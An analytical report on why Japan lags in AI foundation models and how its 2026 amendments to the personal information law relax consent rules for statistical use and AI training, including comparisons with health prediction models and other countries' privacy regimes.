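Japan is furthest behind in foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI counts 50 American models from 2025 on that list, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, with one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. Japan does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart, which covers only selected places. Japan may still have had a model on the list, but the chart would probably have included it if it had more than one.

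Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so it could overlook a good Japanese-language model that few foreigners cite. But this can explain only part of Japan's lag, since Korean has fewer speakers than Japanese.

Japan has models of its own. The telecoms company NTT released tsuzumi 2 in October 2025, SoftBank has a family called Sarashina, and the Tokyo company Preferred Networks makes PLaMo. But some models that Japanese companies sell as domestic are built on foreign ones. Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere, and ELYZA, which belongs to the telecoms group KDDI, has built Japanese models on Meta's open-weight Llama. This is a sensible way to save money, but it means counting Japanese brands overstates how much Japan can build by itself.

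It is hard to tell how far these models score below the leaders because their developers mostly publish results on Japanese-language tests, often against models of similar size. Those results help a company that wants a cheap model for Japanese paperwork, but they give little indication of how far the models trail the best ones in science or programming.

Model size gives a rough idea of the gap. NTT designed tsuzumi 2 to run on a single graphics processor, and it has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, had about 3 trillion, a hundred times as many. Yet Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model about the size of tsuzumi 2 from an American non-profit institute, as comparable to Grok 4 on several tests. "Comparable" seems generous, because Stanford HAI's own chart gives the Olmo 3 family 78% on a school mathematics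 competition and Grok 4 93%. Careful training can make up for much of the difference in size on some tests, but this is not evidence that any Japanese developer has done it.

The government funds these developers and buys from them. Since 2024 the industry ministry has helped pay for their computing through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the ministry planned to put about ¥1 trillion over five years into domestic foundation models, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks expected to take part. That is about $1.3 billion a year at the exchange rate of the time, which is more than the private investment Japanese AI companies attracted in 2025 but less than half of what SoftBank said it would pay OpenAI each year.

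The government has so far been a cautious customer. In March 2026, the Digital Agency selected seven domestic language models to try out on Gennai, its AI service for civil servants, including models from NTT's data subsidiary, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. The trial gives these companies feedback from users and a reference to show other customers, but it is not yet a large contract. The agency had also agreed in October 2025 to work with OpenAI on Gennai.

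### Whether Japan needs to match the leaders

Many people in Japanese government and industry think the race to build the largest AI models is the wrong one for Japan. In the foreword to the communications ministry's (総務省) white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), the communications minister sees Japan's opportunity in combining AI with its long-standing strengths, such as telecommunications networks, manufacturing and robots. In the white paper, the ministry concludes that AI use in Japan is still low but finds progress in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines in the real world.

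Trade gives this view some support, because Japan earns money from the AI boom without leading in models. The Japan Foreign Trade Council (日本貿易会, 2025) forecast that demand from AI and data centres would raise exports of electrical goods and general machinery. The forecast for electrical goods seems to have come true. Jiji Press' *Japan's Current Account Surplus Hits Record High in FY 2025* (2026) reports that electronic components, including semiconductors, drove a 3.3% rise in exports in the year to March 2026.

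Japan's strength in equipment and materials also gives it some bargaining power. TSMC could not easily make Nvidia's chips without Japanese suppliers, and Japan used this position in July 2023, when it restricted exports of 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. The dependence is therefore mutual, which is unusual between a colony and its ruler. But the United States could switch off a model overnight, as it did in June 2026, while a Japanese embargo would take months to affect the supply of chips and would hurt Japanese exporters immediately.

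The white paper gives examples of the alternative. Daikin, an air conditioner maker, has its repair engineers wear cameras, and software it built with the Japanese company Fairy Devices checks the video for missed steps. The project won first place in a competition run under the GENIAC programme. Panasonic uses AI to design parts such as motors, and says this made the calculations seven times faster. Its system learns as it goes, without being trained in advance, so a company may not need a foundation model for this kind of work.

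Other applications do need one, including the office assistants and customer-service agents that make up much of the ministry's list. Robots may also come to need one. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that builds general-purpose models to control robots, raised $600 million in November 2025, more than half of what all Japanese AI companies attracted that year. If its approach works, Japanese manufacturers could end up making excellent robots that run on imported models.

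Japan's lead in robotics is not secure either. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so Chinese factories are gaining more experience with them than factories anywhere else. Specialising in robots and industrial AI is probably a better strategy for Japan than trying to outspend the American laboratories, but Japanese companies would still need access to a good general model that nobody abroad can withdraw.

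## Whether consent rules held Japanese AI back

Japan is furthest behind in large general models, but the bill Matsumoto was defending dealt with personal data. The bill could help Japan catch up only if consent rules had left Japanese developers short of that data. This seems unlikely for the general language models behind chatbots. It is much more plausible for models that predict illness, which need many patient records, though even there consent was only one of several obstacles.

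### Where the old rule got in the way

Japanese law let a company collect ordinary personal information without consent, provided it announced what it would use the information for and kept to that purpose. The company needed consent to collect sensitive personal information, to use information for a new purpose, or to pass personal data to another organisation. A developer that copied names and job titles from public web pages to train a language model, and announced that it was doing so, faced fairly low legal risk.

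The difficulty was with sensitive information, because the consent rule applied in principle even to facts anyone could read online, as the law firm Miyake (三宅法律事務所, 2026) explains in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, a newsletter on what the bill would mean for generative AI. A program that copies the web for training will pick up blogs about living with an illness, posts about religious belief, news reports of crimes and pages about disability on support groups' websites. Training a large language model can involve billions of pages, and no developer could find everyone whose sensitive information appears in them, let alone ask each person for permission.

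Some of these examples are weaker than they look, because the law already had an exception for sensitive information that the person concerned, a public body or a news organisation had made public. The exception would normally cover a patient's own blog or a newspaper's report of a trial, but it would not cover a stranger's post about a neighbour's illness. Software can't reliably tell these cases apart across billions of pages, so the exception helped developers less than its wording suggests. The Commission's secretary-general made a similar point in January 2026, when he said that even fine filters let some sensitive information through.

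Miyake's other complaint is that the old law was unclear. It did not specify whether training a model counted as using the personal information in the text, or whether a finished model still contained personal data, so developers went ahead without knowing how much legal risk they were taking. This probably made large Japanese companies more cautious, since they have more to lose from a dispute with a regulator than a small start-up does. But NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks all still trained language models under the old rule.

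The rule on passing data to others affected a different group of projects. A hospital could avoid asking each patient for consent by anonymising its records, but Miyake points out that this costs money and loses information. Several banks could probably catch more fraud by training a model on all their customers' payments than any could alone, but to pool the payments they would have had to share personal data with each other.

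### The 2023 warning to OpenAI

The Commission first applied the consent rule to a developer of generative AI on 1 June 2023, when it warned OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the two American companies behind ChatGPT. It published a summary the next day. The Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai described the warning in a newsletter, *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023).

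According to the Commission's summary, *OpenAI に対する注意喚起の概要* (2023), OpenAI was not to obtain sensitive personal information about anyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT, without their consent. The only exceptions were those already in the law. The Commission then made four demands about material collected for training:

1. OpenAI had to take the steps needed to keep sensitive information out of what it collected.
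2. As soon as it could after collecting the material, it had to reduce any sensitive information in it as far as possible.
3. If it still found sensitive information, it had to delete it or make the person unidentifiable. It had to do this as soon as possible, and before it turned the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned or the Commission told it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, it had to comply unless it had a legitimate reason to refuse.

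The Commission also barred OpenAI from handling sensitive information in the prompts of users who had chosen not to let it train on them, unless it had a legitimate reason. OpenAI also had to explain in Japanese, to both users and non-users, what it used personal information for.

The warning was mild. The Commission used its power to give guidance, so it imposed no fine and did not order OpenAI to withdraw or retrain anything. It said only that it might act again if it found new causes for concern. Italy's data protection authority had gone further about two months earlier, when it suspended ChatGPT in Italy until OpenAI made changes. According to MLex's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, privacy experts disagreed about the merits of the Japanese warning but agreed that the Commission probably wanted to show that Japan was paying attention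 before it hosted a meeting of G7 privacy regulators that month.

The regulator's warning to OpenAI gives the minister's argument mixed support. It confirms that the regulator thought the consent rule covered text collected from the web for training, which had been in some doubt. But it also shows that the rule required little in practice. A developer with decent filters can meet the standard of "as far as possible", and developers filter their training text for quality anyway. OpenAI was the leading company in the field when it received the warning, and it stayed near the top afterwards.

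There are reasons to think the rule burdened Japanese developers more than OpenAI, perhaps unfairly. Japanese text is a small part of what OpenAI trains on, while a company building a model for Japanese users depends on it. A Japanese company also has its offices, customers and reputation in Japan, so it can't take a letter from the Commission as lightly. But this burden doesn't explain why American models are so much better at mathematics and programming, which have very little to do with people's medical histories.

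When it published the summary on 2 June, the Commission also warned organisations in Japan that used AI. A company that put customers' personal data into a prompt without consent might break the law if the AI provider used the data for anything beyond answering, and the company was supposed to check that the provider would not train on it. This warning may have slowed the use of AI in offices as much as the warning to OpenAI slowed AI development. Companies could address the problem by signing a contract with the provider that ruled out training.

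### What companies told the government

If the consent rules had been blocking many AI projects, the government's review of data use should have found some. A study group under the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council carried out the review. It included business groups, lawyers and academics, most of whom wanted Japan to use more data.

The basic policy adopted by the Cabinet, *データ利活用制度の在り方に関する基本方針* (2025), explains why Japan gets so little value from its data. Companies and government offices still do much of their work without computers, or have systems too old to run the latest tools. Departments that have digital records use them for their own work and rarely share them. Organisations store the same facts in different formats. Owners of data gain little by sharing it, and they worry about leaks of private information and trade secrets.

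In the policy, the Cabinet reported a complaint that the consent rule for passing data to third parties was in some ways less flexible than European law and made it hard to combine data. But this was one of many problems, which the Cabinet thought reinforced each other. A hospital with paper files can't contribute much to an AI model even if every patient consents.

The study group met for the last time on 27 January 2026. According to the minutes, the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *第16回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2026), Iwamura of the business federation Keidanren was disappointed that the government would not propose a new law on data use across industries. He understood the reason to be that there were not enough facts to justify one. The government had decided instead to amend an existing law and set up a system for certifying businesses that use data held by the state.

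Iwamura was talking about a separate law, not the amendment to the personal information law, which went ahead. Still, the missing facts would have been much the same, namely examples of socially useful projects that existing law prevented. He said there would be a case for a new law if companies later found projects blocked by the personal information law or other rules.

Other members had noticed the same thing. Tanno, from an association of consumer advisers, recalled that people used to blame the personal information law for Japan's low use of data. She worried that so few concrete plans had appeared now that the government was about to remove that obstacle. The officials' slides listed three examples. Okada, a lawyer, recalled that the group had struggled to find out what data anyone wanted. Tatsumi, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, thought earlier efforts had failed partly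 because nobody knew what data the government held or how it was organised.

The drug industry's representative came closest to describing a real obstacle. He said that in quite a few cases, patients had agreed to further use of their data but had not clearly agreed to use by companies. The public bodies holding the data, including the national medical research agency, hesitated to release it. He hoped that the new exception in the personal information law would help. This is a problem with consent, but it comes from vague wording on old forms, and the patients had not been asked about use by companies and refused.

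Nobody at the meeting named a project that had failed because of the consent rules. There may still have been some, since companies seldom announce what they have abandoned, and a cautious legal department can stop an idea before it becomes a project. But the members had good reason to mention a strong example if they knew of one. The evidence suggests the rules more likely caused delay and hesitation than held back the whole industry.

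Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer who sat on the study group, makes the stronger claim in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* (2026) that relying on consent has "proved unworkable" for pandemic response and large public-health studies. He gives no example, but the claim is plausible, since researchers who need nearly everyone's records can't wait for millions of people to answer consent requests.

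Ochiai also describes obstacles that changing the consent rules would not remove. A single ethics committee can review a clinical trial for all the hospitals taking part, but a 2025 survey found that only about 1.3% of multi-hospital trials in Japan worked this way. Many medical records are also not yet electronic, though the government hopes that almost all will be by the end of 2030.

### What patient records add to a model

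A general language model learns grammar, facts and reasoning from enormous amounts of text, most of it not about private individuals. Medical and criminal records would add some specialised knowledge, but a developer could build an excellent model for writing software without them.

Models that predict what people will do are different because they have to learn from records of people. A lender needs to know who repaid past loans, and an online shop needs to know what its customers bought. Under the old law, a company could use its own customers' records for purposes it had announced. The consent rule mainly limited companies' ability to pool records, so it favored those that already had huge collections, many of them American platforms with Japanese users. The bill's supporters therefore have a fair argument about competition, though it concerns advertising and shopping more than national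 independence.

Records matter most in health, and two recent models show how they can be used. Both take a person's diagnoses so far, in order, and predict what comes next, similar to how a language model predicts the next word in a sentence. By repeating this, they can simulate many possible futures for the same patient and count how often a disease appears.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The other model is from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on Cosmos, a database that Epic builds from the records of participating health organisations.

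The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who later developed the disease than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

| | Delphi-2M | Curiosity-0826-4B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 402,799 | 172 million |
| Parameters | 2.2 million | 4.3 billion |
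| What it predicts | First diagnoses of over 1,000 diseases, and death | Diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, hospital stays and death |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.76 on average for the next diagnosis, 0.70 ten years ahead | 0.80 for return to hospital within 30 days, 0.82 to 0.94 for death |
| Access to the records | Volunteers who agreed to research | Records without identifying details, which US law lets hospitals share under certain conditions without asking patients |

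The two sets of scores are not comparable because the teams tested different predictions on different people. Shmatko and colleagues compared people of similar age and the same sex. This makes the test harder, since age alone predicts a good deal of illness.

Both teams found that more data helps. With about 400,000 people, Shmatko and colleagues got the best results from models of around 2 million parameters, and larger models did no better. Epic had more than 400 times as many patients and could make use of a model about 2,000 times as large. An earlier Epic paper, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), had reported that results improved predictably as both the model and the dataset grew. So the minister's supporters are right that the supply of records is a constraint in this field.

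The benefits are modest relative to the number of patients. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's lives from age 60, Delphi-2M got about 17% of diagnoses right in the first year, compared with 12% to 13% for a prediction based only on age and sex. Delphi-2M roughly matched the risk scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than one ordinary blood test.

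Epic's model scored 0.80 at predicting return to hospital, compared with 0.72 for a conventional model built only for that task. Compared with Epic's previous model, its predictions of new chronic diseases barely changed, and those for asthma were slightly worse. Its errors in predicting blood test results were 18% to 46% smaller. Nagarathnam and colleagues think recording the values more finely was part of the reason, but they changed several things at once and couldn't separate the effects. Both teams tested their models on old records, and neither has yet shown that patients do better when doctors use its model.

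Delphi-2M is evidence that useful health AI can be built with consent. Its training data came from UK Biobank, a research programme that recruited about 500,000 volunteers in Britain between 2006 and 2010. Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model, without retraining it, on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, where researchers can use national health registries without asking each person. Its average AUC there was 0.67, close to the 0.69 it scored in the equivalent British test.

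Relying on consent does bias the data, however, and this is the best scientific argument against it. People who volunteer for research tend to be healthier, richer and better educated than those who don't, so a model trained on their data learns a distorted picture of the population. UK Biobank recruited people mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so its data contains nobody who died young. Recruiting more of the same sort of people would not fix the problem.

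Poor records also cause distortions, with or without consent. For some diseases that appear only in hospital data, Delphi-2M predicted a rate about ten times as high in people who already had other hospital records as in people who had none. Many participants' hospital records were missing, so the predictions partly reflected which records the researchers had. Japan's mixture of paper files and incompatible formats would cause the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

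Artificial medical records may also reduce the need to share real ones. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate artificial medical histories, then trained a new copy of the model on those alone. The copy scored 0.74, only slightly below the original. One group would still need access to real patient records, but other developers could then train their models on the artificial histories.

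Japan already had enough records for a model of Delphi-2M's size. A 2017 law lets certified organisations collect records from hospitals and prepare them for research unless a patient objects, and the Cabinet's policy put the number of people covered at about 5 million in 2025. That is more than twelve times the number used to train Delphi-2M, but only about 3% of the number Epic used. Hospitals join by voluntary contract, so the collection grows slowly. The old rules therefore allowed a good research model but made it very difficult to build anything on Epic's scale, although even Japan's entire population is smaller than Epic's training set.

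### Data compared with computing power and researchers

Epic's model needed little computing power to train. The training run took about 3.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, the run would take about 22,000 hours at 40% of the chip's top speed. Renting the chip for that long would cost well under $100,000 at ordinary prices, which any big Japanese hospital group or drug company could afford. That figure excludes salaries, trial runs and the much larger cost of gathering the records.

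In health, then, data is scarcer than computing power, so a law that releases data could make a real difference. For frontier language models, computing power is scarcer than data. Anyone can copy much of the text they are trained on from the web, but a few companies have most of the computers and the people who know how to use them. The private money that Japanese AI companies raise would pay for little of either.

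The leading developers rank methods and computing power above this kind of data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of building and training models. He still considered computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods by running many experiments, which need chips.

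Epic's own work is a small example of what better methods can do. Its new model equalled or beat its predecessor on most of the tasks they shared, although it processed 56% fewer tokens, the units into which the records are divided. The researchers had chosen their training settings more carefully and mixed the data more thoroughly. They also used 2.2 times as much computing power in total, so better methods only partly explain the result. But they got more out of each record, which obtaining more consent would not have achieved.

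Some kinds of data do matter for general models, such as expert answers, worked solutions and examples of people completing tasks on computers. Developers can get these with consent by paying people to produce them. Conversations with users are also valuable, and the companies with the most users have the most of them. Gaining more customers would help a Japanese developer catch up more than getting access to other organisations' hospital files.

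Health AI seems to be the strongest case for the bill on grounds of competitiveness. Success there would do little to address the minister's warning, because Japanese banks and ministries would remain just as dependent on foreign general models. But Japan has an ageing population and universal health insurance, and a medical model costs little to train, so the country might do well in health AI even if it never builds a rival to ChatGPT. Someone defending the bill could therefore argue that Japan should not compete in frontier models at all.

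### Whether the leaders have looser rules

The United States leads in AI and also gives companies the most freedom with personal data. In its June 2025 comparison, Japan's Cabinet said the country has separate federal laws for medical and financial data and state laws such as California's, but no equivalent of Europe's system for sharing data. Large technology companies build AI with data they collect from their own users, and the federal regulator mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. Taken alone, the American example would suggest that loose rules explain success in AI.

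China is a poor fit for the claim that consent rules hold AI back. Its 2021 personal information law makes consent the normal basis for using personal data and requires separate consent for sensitive data. Its 2023 rules for generative AI repeat that developers need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. On paper, this is at least as strict as Japan's old law. Enforcement may be much more lenient towards companies the government wants to succeed, and the state has wide access to data. Even so, China reached second place in AI without first removing consent requirements from its laws.

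South Korea is probably the best comparison for Japan, as a rich neighbour with a strong electronics industry and a privacy law that also relied heavily on consent. In 2020 it amended the law to let companies use and share pseudonymised data for statistics and scientific research without consent. Japan created its own category of pseudonymised data that year but generally did not let companies share it with others. In 2025 the Korean regulator sought a further amendment to let developers train AI on original personal data, with the regulator's approval, where pseudonymised data would not be enough.

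South Korea has more notable AI models than Japan. Private investment, which was higher in Korean AI companies than in Japanese ones, is a more likely explanation than Korea's looser rule on pseudonymised data. The rule might have helped a little, but Korea's notable models are mostly general-purpose, and pseudonymised customer or patient records contribute little to such models.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not always require consent, despite the EU's reputation for strict privacy law. A company can use ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. For health data, the EU adopted a regulation in 2025 that will oblige hospitals to make records available for approved research. According to the Cabinet's comparison, this scheme does not require consent when pseudonymised records go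 to third parties. In that respect the EU's rules are looser than Japan's old ones, which helps to explain why the Japanese complaint was about inflexibility compared with the EU.

The European Commission went further in November 2025 with its Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to digital laws. The package would state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. It would also tolerate small amounts of sensitive data in training material if developers try to avoid collecting it and remove what they find, unless removal would take disproportionate effort. In 2023 Japan's regulator, working under a different law, had similarly asked OpenAI to filter out sensitive data from the web as well as possible.

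Yet Europe remains far behind the United States and China in building large models, even though it has had a legal alternative to consent since 2018. Across these five places, looser consent rules aren't clearly associated with success in AI. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, particularly since the United States and China also have the largest economies, but they make it unlikely that consent rules are the deciding factor.

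Japan has also loosened rules on training data before. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let developers copy most published works to train AI without permission. It was one of the most permissive such rules in the world, and according to Ochiai, people sometimes describe the new exception for personal data as its counterpart. Text and images matter far more to a general model than medical records do, so the copyright rule should have given Japanese developers the larger advantage. Yet Japan fell further behind in foundation models in the years that followed. It might have done worse under a stricter rule, but looser access to training material was evidently not enough to keep it level with its rivals.

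## How the new law allows data use without consent

The new exception in the amended personal information law has stricter conditions than the copyright rule people compare it with. A developer using the exception has to announce what it is doing with the data, produce only one kind of result and share the data with almost nobody, whereas the copyright rule lets a developer copy a news site without telling anyone. But the new exception also intrudes more on privacy, because it can cover records that nobody outside a shop or a hospital has seen.

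Article 30-2(1) lets a business collect sensitive personal information that is already public. Article 30-2(5) lets a business that holds personal data, public or not, give it to someone else. An AI developer can therefore get a hospital's unpublished records under these provisions only if the hospital chooses to hand them over. Short accounts of the law tend to merge the two permissions, which makes it sound as if developers may take medical records without the hospital's agreement. Both permissions depend on the definition of statistical use in Article 2(13).

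### What counts as statistical use

Watanabe divides the definition into five parts, and an activity has to meet all of them:

1. It starts from a large body of information. Analysing what 100,000 people buy would qualify, but judging whether one person is creditworthy would not.
2. It extracts facts about the items in that body of information, then classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them. Sorting purchases by age and region is an example. Compiling a profile of one shopper is not.
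3. It produces information about general tendencies or characteristics, such as how common a disease is, rather than a guess about whether a particular person has it.
4. The result is not information about any individual. A table of totals passes this test and a personal score fails it.
5. It belongs to the activities that the Commission has listed in its rules as posing little risk to people's rights and interests.

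The fourth part of the definition matters most. The law firm Miyake's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案逐条解説* (2026), a clause-by-clause guide to the bill, reduces the definition to whether the output goes back to an individual. Under that test, personal recommendations, targeted advertising and any analysis meant to re-identify people fall outside the exception, even if a company calls them "statistics" or "AI training". The government accepts that AI development can qualify, although not every stage of training will.

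Parliament left the fifth part to the Commission, which has not yet written it. In its January 2026 policy paper, the Commission expected to use its own rules to limit the exception to low-risk cases. It could narrow the exception considerably without going back to parliament.

The old law generally didn't cover finished statistics either, since they are not about anyone in particular. The consent rules applied earlier, when a company collected or received the records it wanted to turn into statistics. In *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025), the Commission said it wanted to change this because businesses increasingly wanted to pool their data and analyse it together, and because results that no longer correspond to any individual are unlikely to harm anyone.

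That reasoning is sound for a table of totals. It is weaker for the weeks or months before the table exists, when the company making it holds identifiable records that an employee could copy or a hacker could steal. The definition does not protect the records during this period, so the other conditions have to.

### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

Article 30-2(1) allows a business to collect sensitive information without consent if it needs the information only for statistical use, either its own or that of someone it passes the information to. The information must be public when the business collects it, and the business must already have published its name and a description of what it intends to do. The article does not cover ordinary personal information, because businesses never needed consent to collect it.

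Watanabe's examples of public information are a medical history in someone's open profile and facts in newspaper articles or published interviews. Information from a closed database doesn't count, even if the same fact is available elsewhere. According to Miyake's newsletter on generative AI, pages with restricted access and pages the owner has already deleted are probably excluded too.

Most of those examples were already lawful to collect under the old law's narrower exception for published facts. The new rule matters more for pages written by someone other than the person they describe, such as a post about a neighbour's illness. If the only test is whether the information was public when collected, a developer can now collect that post, although the neighbour never agreed to its publication. This slightly worsens the loss of control the neighbour suffered when the post was published.

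Miyake sees some protection in the requirement that the business "need" the information. It reads this to mean that developers may keep sensitive facts they unavoidably collect with other data, but may not seek them out. The firm expects developers to keep filtering, and to stop collecting from a particular site when someone with standing asks, as the Commission told OpenAI in 2023. Filtering is harder for pictures, since a photograph can reveal a disability or attendance at a religious ceremony without any text.

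Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and an authority on information law, defends this part of the exception in an interview with the legal website Business Lawyers, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). Like Miyake, he considers it unrealistic to ask for consent from everyone whose sensitive information a program collects from the web. He adds that the old rule mainly deterred the companies that took it seriously.

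### Passing personal data to someone else

Article 30-2(5) makes an exception to the usual rules that personal data can be given to a third party only with consent and used only for announced purposes. It allows a shop that collected purchase records for a loyalty scheme to give them to an AI developer without asking its customers, even though they joined for the discounts.

Unlike the rule on collection, this one does not require the information to be public, and it makes no exception for sensitive information. The statute also imposes no general duty to remove names first. Watanabe's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026) identifies the use of medical histories with names and addresses as the main dispute in parliament.

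The recipient can be another business or a public body, with extra requirements if it is abroad, and all of its purposes for the data must be statistical. The parties also have to meet these conditions:

- Both publish their names and a description of the planned statistical use.
- They agree in writing or electronically, and the agreement states that the transfer relies on Article 30-2(5).
- The recipient keeps the notice public for as long as it handles the data. If the planned use changes, both parties normally have to publish the change beforehand. For a formality such as a new company name, they can do so soon afterwards.
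- The recipient uses the data only as far as the published statistical use requires.
- The recipient does not pass the data on again under the exception, and may give it to others only in a few cases set out in the statute.

A business can usually change its purpose for using data to one reasonably related to the original, but it can use data obtained under the exception only for the published purpose. Miyake points out that this limit also applies within a company, so a research team could not give the data to the sales department.

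The strictness of the limit will depend on how much detail the notice must contain. Miyake wonders whether "to pre-train a language model" would be enough, or whether a developer would have to state how much text it is using and what it wants the model to do better. If the Commission accepts vague descriptions, one notice could cover almost any general model. The ban on using the data to judge or target individuals would still apply, because it comes from the definition of statistical use, which no notice can override.

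The notice is also the only way most people could find out that their data is being used. Watanabe expects it to cover the source and type of data, the planned use, any transfer to others and a contact point. A developer would have to keep the notice posted for as long as it held the training data, even after the model was on sale. But the conditions do not require either company to leave out the records of someone who objects, or to tell each person, and few people will check the websites of every shop and clinic they have used. Committees in both houses asked the Commission to monitor these notices and publish information about them, which Watanabe takes to mean some kind of central list. A searchable list would make the notices much more useful.

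Companies can already have data analysed without consent by hiring a contractor, since the law does not treat a contractor as a third party. The client has to supervise the contractor, but neither has to publish anything. Watanabe advises companies to consider this option first. Hiring a contractor doesn't suit a developer that wants to train its own model, because the new Article 30-3 forbids contractors to use a client's data beyond the job they were hired for. The exception is mainly useful when the recipient wants to build something of its own or combine data from several companies. Services that combine data in this way are spreading across industries, according to Watanabe's *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法* (2026).

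Article 31-3 creates a parallel rule for data about a person that does not by itself identify them, such as browsing history, location or a phone's advertising identifier. The old law required the sender to check for consent if the recipient was likely to hold such data as personal data, for instance because it could match the identifier to a customer account. The new rule allows a transfer without consent for statistical use, on much the same conditions. A recipient that connects the data to identifiable people has the same duties as one that received their names. Otherwise companies could avoid those duties by removing names before the transfer and having the recipient restore them.

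### An invented example

Suppose a developer in Tokyo wants to build a model that predicts demand for household goods by season, region and age. The developer starts with public blogs, because people write there about what they buy and why.

The developer first publishes a notice with its name, a description of the project, and a statement that some posts may contain information about health or religion. Its program then copies the blogs. Most posts contain nothing sensitive, so the developer would not have needed consent to collect them under the old law either. One blogger describes buying softer food for a sister who has cancer. Under the old law, the developer would normally have needed the sister's consent to collect that information. Now it can collect it without her consent, though it should still filter out what it doesn't need. It cannot copy posts from a members-only patients' forum.

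The developer then approaches a retailer that has the purchase records of 100,000 customers. These records are not public, so the two companies have to rely on the rule for transfers. Both publish the planned use, and they sign an agreement that cites Article 30-2(5). The retailer removes the names, which the model doesn't need, and sends the records. Neither company asks the customers for consent. An adult customer who reads the notice and objects has no general right to stop the transfer.

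If the model finds that households in snowy regions stock up on cold medicine two weeks earlier than those elsewhere, the developer can sell that finding to anyone, because it is not about any one person. The law would treat the developer's other plans for the data differently.

| What the developer does next | Within the conditions? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes average spending by age group and region | Yes, if the groups are large | A very small group could reveal a person or a single shop |
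| Uses the purchase records for an unrelated forecasting model | Probably only after both companies publish the new use | The original notice does not cover it |
| Works out which bloggers are also customers | No | It matches records person by person |
| Scores each customer's likelihood of buying a product | No | The result is about an individual |
| Sends coupons to the customers most likely to buy | No | It uses the data to target individuals |
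| Searches the blogs for information about job applicants | No | Hiring is not statistical use |
| Gives the purchase records to another developer to train a model | No | The exception allows only one transfer |
| Gives the blogs to another developer for statistical use | Yes, if its notice covered this and both meet the conditions for transfers | The developer collected the blogs itself, so this is their first transfer |
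| Sells the purchase records to an advertising company | No | It could lead to a fine |

Watanabe lists linking one person's records from several services among the things that remain difficult to justify even under the exception. This matters for health as well as shopping, because a model that predicts illness works best with each patient's whole history, which may be spread over several hospitals. If the Commission adopts this reading, hospitals could give their records to a developer, but the developer might not be able to link each patient's records. The exception would then be much less useful in health, where the argument for it is strongest.

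The definition does not clearly require that result, because it restricts what the analysis produces rather than each step in it. A developer could link two hospitals' records, train a general model and discard the links without producing a score for anyone. The Commission would have to decide whether the benefit justifies temporarily creating more detailed files, which would be more damaging in a leak than either hospital's records alone.

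### Other new exceptions to consent

The 2026 amendments also loosen the existing exception to the consent requirement for purposes such as safety, public health and children's welfare. A business no longer has to show that consent would be difficult to obtain, as long as it has reasonable grounds for not obtaining it.

This helps when an organisation could easily reach the person but asking would be wrong or would defeat the purpose. For example, a bank that wants to warn other banks about a suspected fraudster can't reasonably ask the suspect for permission. Watanabe suggests weighing the public interest, the urgency, the alternatives, the disadvantage to the person, and whether the organisation could explain its decision afterwards. He advises companies to record their reasons because the phrase is open to interpretation.

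The "reasonable grounds" wording may matter more for public health than the exception for statistics. A health authority tracing an outbreak needs to know who is infected, and statistical use cannot identify those people. The complaint that consent is unworkable in a pandemic therefore mostly supports the "reasonable grounds" wording, which the government could have proposed without the exception for AI.

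Another new exception covers use that is plainly not against the person's will and so does not harm their rights or interests. The standard examples are a booking site that sends a guest's details to the hotel, and a bank that sends a customer's details abroad to complete a transfer. The test is what the person would reasonably expect. According to Watanabe, a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Committees in both houses asked the Commission to define in its rules which cases qualify, so that companies do not decide for themselves what their customers would want.

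The amendments also make explicit that hospitals can count as academic research institutions, which have their own exception. Watanabe warns that a company can't use that exception for product development or sales by calling the work research.

### Face data and children under 16

Some of the amendments give people more control, most clearly over face data. A new category covers facial measurements that software has converted into a code for recognising the person, if a business can easily take the measurements without the person noticing. The category does not cover ordinary photographs or cameras that only count how many people are in a station.

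A business that uses face recognition will have to give its name and address, the name of its representative, its purpose, the features it records and how people can make requests. A sign that says only "face recognition in use" will not be enough. With some exceptions, people will be able to demand that a business stop using their face data even if it has broken no rules. In parliament, someone pointed out that a business might have to scan a person's face again to find the data it was supposed to delete. The government replied that the business could do so temporarily, for that purpose only.

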